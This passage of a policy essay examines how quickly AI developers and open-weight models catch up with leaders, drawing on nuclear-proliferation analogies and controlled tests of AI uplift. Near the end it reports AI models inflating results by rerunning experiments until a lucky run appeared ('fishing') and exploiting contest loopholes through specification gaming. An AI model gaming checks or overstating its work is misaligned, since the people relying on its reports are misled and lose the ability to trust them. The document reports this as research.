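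| Yearly fall in cost | Extra wait before the developer can afford ten failures |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | About 3 years 6 months |
| 3-fold | About 2 years 2 months |
| 10-fold | About 1 year |
| 50-fold | About 7 months |

These waits are rough because they ignore the fixed cost and the fall in prices during the learning itself. But they suggest that even a large shortage of know-how is a modest financial obstacle when costs fall quickly. A developer that needed a hundred failures would wait only about twice as long as one that needed ten. The learning itself could still be slow, since a hundred failures of two months each would take almost 17 years one after another.

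### Whether the gap will last

Secrecy is the first argument for a lasting gap between leading AI companies and their rivals, but rivals can often work the secrets out. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 and almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was to keep competitors from copying its work quickly. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others identify what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, by Epoch AI's measure. Knowing that something is possible can also save rivals effort.

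Data may be a better barrier. Leading companies spend billions of dollars on it, and a competitor can't reconstruct a private collection by reading a paper. But the competitor can get some of the benefit by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had used large-scale distillation campaigns against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

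In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho estimates that distillation can cut the computation a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation works less well for small models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 71.5 percent on a hard science test, a fairly large student model scored 62.1 percent and a very small one 33.8 percent. A leading developer can also withhold its best model from the public so that others can't distill it.

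Engineering on large clusters of chips is the part of AI that most resembles running a centrifuge cascade. During the training of GPT-4.5, rare bugs produced wrong results without any visible failure, and Weights & Biases reports that engineers needed extensive work to find them. This work seems to involve tacit knowledge, and people who have done it are surely better at it, but a follower may never need that knowledge. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold, a run that once took 10,000 chips takes 1,000 for the same length of time, and a small cluster is easier to keep working. The number of machines a centrifuge program needs does not shrink while its engineers learn.

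Ho gives further reasons to expect the leaders to stay ahead. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and testing new ideas often takes large experiments. The leaders can also copy their rivals. Even a rival that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would keep advancing in that time. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

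These arguments are good on who will have the best model but much weaker on safety, because a developer that always stays a year behind still reaches every fixed level of danger, a year later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws this conclusion, predicting that whatever appears at the frontier will probably be widely available within a year. The gap would last longer for a dangerous ability that depends on private data, or if companies stopped releasing the weights of strong models and protected them well.

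Most people who might misuse a model will never train one from scratch, so N in the simple model matters little to them. They need only one capable developer to release a model's weights, or one thief to steal them and pass them on. They then have to learn how to run and adapt a model that already works. They may still lack the practical skill to act on its advice, and cheaper computing does not directly give them that skill.

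## How long AI developers have taken to catch up with the leaders

How soon the public gets a strong open-weight model depends on how quickly companies that release their models' weights can catch up with those that don't. The record of how long this takes goes back to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing its weights.

### Copying GPT-3

Ben Cottier traced how models similar to GPT-3 spread in Rethink Priorities' 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper, but DeepMind was not trying to copy GPT-3. Meta was the first developer to try and succeed, and it published its model, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

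Most of those 23 months passed before Meta started the project, which Cottier estimates took 78 days. Counting from the date of OpenAI's paper exaggerates how hard it was to catch up, much as counting all nineteen years does for Iran.

DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model in 2020. Cottier thinks they didn't because they hadn't realized how useful it would be, or how predictably models would improve as they got larger. If OpenAI had published nothing, he guesses another developer would have found this out in about six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

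Most other developers needed more than the idea. Cottier ranks computing power as the biggest obstacle and engineering experience as the next. Data and algorithms mattered less, because collecting the data was fairly cheap and most of the algorithms were public. His estimates for the two projects are as follows:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
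| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Copying GPT-3 took about an eighth of the money and fewer than half the people that developing it had taken. Part of the saving came from better chips, and part from published advice and free software. But Meta, which made one such copy, still spent about $2.50 on other computing for every dollar it spent on its final training run, compared with about $3 at OpenAI. These estimates are too rough to show a difference between the two companies, but they suggest that a developer with a detailed paper to work from still had to run many experiments of its own.

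Cottier also estimated how far money can replace skill. With about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 in 2022, because nearly everything had to work the first time. With about $10 million, a developer could fail more often and would need less expertise, but it would still need about four people with two years' combined experience of training models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Nobody has tested the estimate.

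EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was the only other group known to have set out to copy GPT-3, and it had not succeeded by late 2022. It had trained and released a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it probably lacked computing power more than skill. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of GPT-3's kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one.

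### Inside Meta's training run

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that Meta published its working notes along with the model so that other researchers could build on them. A forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes 114 pages of notes covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

Much of the trouble was with hardware. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, report that the run used 992 chips for about two months. In that time the team had to restart it by hand at least 35 times and replace over 100 machines. At each manual restart they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. They estimate that the software also restarted the run automatically more than 70 times. *OPT-175B*, a separate reading of the log, concludes that the run was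 active only 52 to 59 percent of the time.

The other problem was the training itself. Engineers track a measure of the model's errors, called the loss, which should fall as training continues. In Meta's run it sometimes shot up instead. The team found that it could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier copy of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. It learned to choose the copy by checking two other measurements that tended to go wrong when the loss did. Some of its other ideas failed. For example, it tried a simpler training method, but progress stalled and it switched back.

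An experienced team would probably have wasted less time on this, and deciding when to intervene in a training run takes judgment. But Zhang and colleagues wrote down most of what they learned, including when they changed the learning rate, so it was no longer very tacit. They also avoided some failures by leaving out collections of text that had made training unstable in trials on a model less than a hundredth of the size. Centrifuge engineers could not learn nearly as much from a small model of a rotor.

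OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten standard tests and did worse on three. On one of those three, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it tested GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's service.

Software has since taken over much of the repair work. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on about 16,000 chips, the run failed 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Automatic systems dealt with about 99 percent of these failures, while people had handled about a third of the restarts during the OPT run. PCR went through a similar change, in which equipment took over a chore that had needed an expert on call.

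Courses now teach some of the practical knowledge needed to train large language models. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) passes on lessons from training runs on the laboratory's supercomputers, including how to restart a run automatically. It is for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. That is still a fairly small group, with access to a very rare kind of machine.

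### DeepSeek and its $5.6 million

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first model to reason this way, a little over four months earlier. DeepSeek was less than two years old, although the hedge fund behind it already had AI researchers and a large stock of chips.

R1's apparently low cost alarmed investors. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covered only the official training of V3. It left out salaries and, as DeepSeek said, earlier research and trial experiments. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, which assumes that one already has V3.

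DeepSeek probably left out much more computing than it reported. Final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined. If DeepSeek's share was similar, V3 would have required between $24 million and $56 million of computing in all.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 still took only about a tenth as much computation as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated. DeepSeek's engineers had also invented some of the methods that saved them computing power. So R1 is good evidence that a skilled newcomer can catch up in months once it knows what to aim for, though it does little to show that anybody with $6 million could have done the same.

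### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual way to measure catching up is to find when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. It measures the lag as the number of days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least that score to the release of the open weights.

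The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Lags measured on release day therefore make open models look closer to the leaders than they are on average.

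The lag also depends on the subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI study from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, looked at slightly older models and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

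The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The likely reason is that developers train their models on the public questions, or on very similar ones. Some of the difference may come from how the tests are run, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting services, and a badly configured service can make an open model look worse than it is.

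CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, found that DeepSeek's V4 was about two months behind the leaders on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On a programming test that CAISI does not publish, V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. CAISI works for a government that would like American companies to be ahead, but it committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

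Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished programming test, and about six months behind overall.

Here are the main estimates together:

| What is compared | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
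| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| DeepSeek V4 on DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's tests | 8 months | CAISI |
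| Open-weight models on private tests, 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The main point is that all of these gaps are under a year. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is much less certain. The LessWrong analysis finds that it was smallest around the release of R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that it was widest at almost the same time, at nearly ten months in December 2024, and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. Both use reasonable methods, but on different tests.

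A single release can also mislead people. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, beat the best American models in a test of website coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then tried the model on hacking tasks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models.

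### Why a short lag says little about beginners

The leaders' best models may not be public, so the true lag is probably longer than any of these figures. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Similarly, DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but published the results a year later, so outsiders would have thought it a year slower than it was.

A lag can also be shorter than the time a developer needed to learn how to build the model. Ho uses three months as a typical length for a training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the Claude model it matched, so Moonshot had started before that Claude model was public, unless it needed only a short extra round of training on top of Kimi K3. Moonshot was already working on much the same problems as Anthropic and was a little behind. Iran's engineers, by contrast, had a finished design and spent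 years trying to make it work.

Very few developers set these records. Only 23 of the 324 open-weight models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* were better than every open model before them. Many of the others were small models that nobody expected to lead, but the rest must include plenty of serious attempts. Attempts that failed before release do not appear in the data. The lag is therefore calculated only from successes, and has the same flaw as an average time for centrifuge programs that leaves out the ones that gave up.

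The companies that do set records are rich and experienced. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and has released language models since 2021. In 2022 it helped train GLM-130B, one of the models in Cottier's study. According to CAISI, investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Z.ai had about five years of practice by June 2026, when its lag was six months. A group starting from nothing today would not have that experience.

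Money and experience don't guarantee that a developer will catch up. Meta copied GPT-3 in 2022, and its largest Llama 3.1 model was only 71 days behind the leaders in July 2024, by Raschka's measure. Llama 4 then disappointed many users in 2025, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning its biggest version, Behemoth. Meta spent heavily on hiring to recover. Thinking Machines Lab, a $12 billion startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, released its first model in 2026. The model trailed the best Chinese open-weight models, and the company had reportedly trained it partly on the outputs of an older Kimi model.

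Roughly as Hymans would expect, poor technical choices and weak management seem at least as likely as missing know-how to explain these cases. Meta had people who had trained several large models, more chips than DeepSeek, and access to the same papers. But it had also lost some of its best people, so a shortage of skill may have been part of the problem.

### How know-how moves between developers

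Some of those people founded the French company Mistral. SemiAnalysis refers to the "Mistral exodus" from Meta's laboratory in 2023. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on the first Llama model, and the company released a good small model in September 2023, about five months after it began. This is among the better evidence that people take their skills with them when they move, as Iraq's hired engineers did. But the founders also knew the published research and raised over $100 million in their first weeks, so their earlier experience may not fully explain how quickly they succeeded.

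Hiring experienced people closes the gap, because they can train another model the following year. But hiring also helps the leaders, since, as Ho points out, researchers move in both directions. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A group planning to do harm would find hiring harder still, because it could not advertise and many candidates would refuse or report it.

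Papers can also help developers catch up, at least if they already know the subject well. DeepMind announced its protein program AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 and at first published few details. Within seven months, a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it, because they had worked on protein structure for years and could fill in what DeepMind had left out. Similarly, OpenAI explained little about how it had made its reasoning model o1, but several companies had their own reasoning models within months, helped by knowing that the approach worked.

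Shared code also helps. Meta's team trained OPT-175B with free software from the chipmaker NVIDIA and copied some of its starting settings. Cottier ranks such tools third in importance among the things that sped up the copying of GPT-3, after publicity about what GPT-3 could do and donated computing power. He also describes a cascade in which each release of data, a tool or a small model makes the next, larger model easier for others to build.

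Most open-weight releases add less to this cascade than one might think. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes between releasing weights alone and releasing them with the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. Someone who downloads one can use and adapt it but will learn rather little about how to train the next one. Smaller projects such as OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, also publish the data and code and are much better for learning how to train a model.

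Distillation mostly bypasses the gap, because the follower doesn't have to learn how the other company taught its model to produce its answers. It also doesn't require a huge amount of text. According to Ho, about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. But the follower still needs people who can train a model on that text. To reason well across many kinds of task, the model also has to learn from its own trial and error, and the follower must build the systems for that itself.

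How much distillation has helped Chinese companies is disputed. Anthropic says they have stayed close to the leaders through large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls, but it competes with them and wants tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. An American official, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this would fit Kimi K3's uneven results. A model that has copied another's answers may do well on common tasks and badly on tasks that those answers did not cover. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into the model's hacking ability than into its website design. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese companies' lag should grow when the leaders keep their best models private.

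Stealing a model's weights bypasses the gap. Cottier left theft and leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have mattered by 2022. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. Stolen code and notes instead help the thief train new models, much as Meta's published log helped its readers.

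The easiest way around the gap is to download a model that its developer has released, which requires no skill in training models. In 2022 Cottier estimated that running one copy of BLOOM, an open-weight model about as large as GPT-3, cost $240 a day. He thought one very good computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could set it up within three months. Hundreds or thousands of people had the skill and money to run such a model, when only a handful of organizations could train one. Running a model has since become easier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer were at most a year behind the best models.

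A lag of half a year in cybersecurity does not keep open-weight models harmless. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release. Epoch AI's researchers did not need to know how to train GLM-5.3, but they knew what to ask it for and how to check that the attacks worked, which a beginner might not.

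## Controlled tests of whether instructions or AI help can replace experience

Historical cases can't easily show what a beginner could do with good instructions, because skill, equipment and money usually vary together. Experimenters can separate these factors by choosing who takes part, what they may read and what equipment they get.

### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, Livermore, the weapons laboratory whose first two bombs had failed in 1953, began testing whether people with no weapons experience could design a bomb from published sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which country would get the bomb next. Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The participants could use the laboratory's computers and other unclassified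 help, but not secret documents. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records.

The laboratory had expected the project to last a year. It lasted three, though the physicists worked part-time and put in only about three person-years. They produced what Livermore considered a credible design. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

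Livermore took unusual care to keep tacit knowledge out of the experiment. The physicists could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Harry Collins's laser builders got much of their help through this kind of informal contact.

The result counts against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory. Their interviewees thought a newcomer needed about five years to become useful at designing weapons, yet these newcomers designed one in three years with nobody to teach them. The newcomers said a simpler type of bomb would have taken them much less time, but they found the harder one more appealing. However, the interviewees mostly worked on advanced weapons, and the newcomers' design was a basic one.

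Nobody built the bomb, so the verdict depends on experienced designers' judgment of it on paper. Livermore's designers had presumably expected their own first two bombs to work, but both fizzled. Frank also said the physicists were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the US Department of Energy has blacked out most of the technical content.

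The Livermore experiment also left out producing the nuclear material and building the bomb. Its report estimated that the plants to produce the material would cost about $60 million and employ several hundred people. Running them for one year would therefore take roughly a hundred times as much labor as the whole design had. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012) likewise argues that designing a bomb on paper is a very small task compared with producing the material and assembling the device. The experiment tested only design, the one step that Iraq, Libya and Iran could skip with their centrifuges because they got the designs from other people.

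Frank argued that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to pass on, and he did not think the experiment had made blueprints more valuable. The experiment doesn't test his claim, because the physicists had no blueprints. They had to work everything out themselves, so they may have understood their design better than a buyer from the Khan network understood a P-1.

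### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on practical work, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

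Each participant worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The staff assessing the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Hardly anyone did:

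| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Chance of a result this good for AI if it made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 76% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The trial had too few successes to show much about the core tasks as a whole. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the odds nearly two thirds of the time.

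AI probably helped people grow cells, and those who had it also succeeded about six days sooner. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks because it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, and AI may have affected who stayed.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

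These results look poor given that, by the time of the trial, leading models were already outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of finding faults in laboratory plans. The details of the trial point to other causes at least as much as to the obvious one, that laboratory work needs hands-on skill that no written answer can supply.

In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a long list, and the models often recommended wrong ones, which is a failure of explicit knowledge. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than the others, but their choices were correct about as often. Experts write the questions in most tests of AI and use the correct technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The participants who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

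More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, a far better result than specialists had expected. The specialists had thought this would be hard to learn without a teacher, because it depends on careful handling and on recognizing healthy cells by eye. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Collins's list of what people learn by working side by side included things an expert can show but not describe. A video can show some of these things to anyone, so this kind of tacit knowledge may not last as long as it did in the 1970s.

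The trial was easier than a real project in that participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one piece of work through to the end. It was harder in that they had only four hours a day for eight weeks and could not ask a biologist for help, as a determined group probably could.

The models in the trial are also old by now. Participants got GPT-5 only on day 28, and several generations have followed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company treats the models it released that July as having "High capability" in biological and chemical risk. That classification follows the company's own rules and doesn't measure what a novice can do with the models, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as an upper limit on how much AI can help. Earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work had ten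 participants or fewer, so they can't provide that limit either.

### AI systems that try to invent

A leading AI model has absorbed more written knowledge about AI research than any human beginner could, so tests of such models give some idea of how much can be done with written knowledge alone. The tests don't completely separate written knowledge from practice, because developers also train models by trial and error on programming problems, which is a sort of practice.

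*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

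GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent by a more generous count, but it made training much slower. Sol also seems to have adapted it from older methods that the model had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reported better results than their methods justified. When they were making little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 called this fishing in its notes. An experienced researcher can catch this by rerunning the experiment and reading the logs. A beginner who relied on the model would be in much the same position as the Libyans, who could not judge the parts they were buying.

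The human method is a demanding standard because Epoch AI chose one that had already succeeded, and most research ideas fail. Many good human researchers, given the same 3,000 hours, might also have found nothing. The test shows that these two models could not match one successful invention, but it doesn't show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the research questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work for long periods on their own. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for chips. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

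The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' problem was poor judgment. Both started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether they worked. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

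People who think research depends on tacit knowledge would predict roughly this, since researchers learn from experience when to give up on an idea and which criticisms matter. But the agents also ignored plain written instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. That looks more like a fault in how developers train these systems than like inexperience, and developers may be able to fix it quickly. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked judgment, creativity or the ability to change course.

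Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have judged different answers too harshly. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. The design is good at showing where a project goes wrong, but it can't measure how often that happens.

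### AI systems that try to copy

The centrifuge programs were trying to reproduce a known result, as is a developer copying an AI model, who can also check the copy against the original's scores. Tests of reproduction are therefore a closer comparison than tests of invention, and AI systems could be good at reproduction for years while still failing at invention.

Epoch AI's test also provides some evidence on copying a published method. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before the study was finished. Their training data probably included the paper on the human method, and both seemed able to recall it. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. Giving the paper to the older Fable 5 was not enough either. Owen and Bye conclude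 that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as well as having one. However, the evidence covers only one method, and the paper may have left out details that any newcomer would need.

A larger test covers 100 papers from a leading AI conference in 2025. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, picked one central result from each and asked four AI agents to reproduce it with whatever the original researchers had released. The best agent in each group did as follows:

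| What the original researchers had released | Results reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% (14 of 34) |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code, though the data were public | 15% (5 of 33) |

The pattern fits the idea that code contains details that papers leave out. But each row covers different papers, and those without code may have been harder in other ways. The numbers are also small, and with 5 successes in 33, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 32 percent.

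Even the result in the top row is surprisingly low, given that agents have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test that also provides the code. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to run. Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents what researchers had published, and the agents had to install the software and get it working on a different computer. Their position was much closer to that of a country that received a shipment from the Khan network.

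People also find it hard to reproduce papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which a researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their code and succeeded with 162, or 64 percent. That figure isn't a fair target for the agents, because the papers were different and the researcher had no similar time limit. But it suggests that a good part of the difficulty comes from incomplete papers, which would slow down an expert too.

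The agents seldom ran out of computing power, and failed attempts used on average only 29 percent of what Salunkhe and colleagues had allowed. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. More computing power would not have fixed that, which is a reason to doubt that falling costs alone will get beginners through their failures. Still, people can explain in words how to check work along the way, and developers can train a model to do it.

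Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best agent overall ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, so the results are a better guide to what a group could do with a downloaded model than to what the best AI can do.

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX*, did test stronger models, in October 2026, though on science and engineering instead of AI training. Their 93 tasks mostly involve simulating physical things, such as antennas, optical devices and materials. An expert had completed each task beforehand, so all of them were possible. The scores of three of the models were:

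| Model | Tasks fully reproduced | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 13% | 58% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 8% | 49% |

Of the 93 tasks, 71 were not fully reproduced by any model. A task counted as reproduced only if the agent scored above 90 percent, so the low figures in the middle column partly reflect a strict standard. The agents were fairly good at setting up and running the simulations and worst at getting results that supported the paper's claim. On one task, involving a device that feeds light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but only 42 percent for the result. Someone who can't tell a good simulation from one that only looks plausible might start building the wrong thing.

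A perfect score on these tests would not show that AI can make a physical product. A simulated antenna has no badly machined parts, and the computer repeats each run exactly. Iraq's engineers understood rotor theory well enough to improve on Karl Heinz Schaab's design, but they could not make a rotor. These tests are much closer to the task of copying an AI model, because a model is software.

### How quickly the results go out of date

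AI systems do best when a computer can score every attempt. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the best known solution in a small contest to train an image classifier quickly, but also exploited loopholes in the rules. Two earlier models had mostly adjusted settings. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 AI models in a similar contest to train a small language model. The company isn't confident that methods found this way would work for training a large language model.

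Scores on such tasks have risen quickly. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to improve a small language model that has finished its main training. This is close to what someone adapting an open-weight model would do. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that the score rose in about six months from 9.9 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent with Opus 4.6, which is now several versions old.

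The invention tests also used models older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which might do better on both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two new models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

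In most of these tests the AI works alone, whereas a small group trying to build a dangerous system would have people working with it. The closest equivalent to the biology trial for AI development is *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. It gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast as the others.

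In the simple cost model, this would shorten the human part of each failed attempt but might not reduce the number of failures. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measured the difference between two models, not the total benefit of having one. It also used a single task with a clear score, the kind that suits AI best. A trial that gave the same task to complete beginners, with and without AI, would better test whether AI can replace experience.
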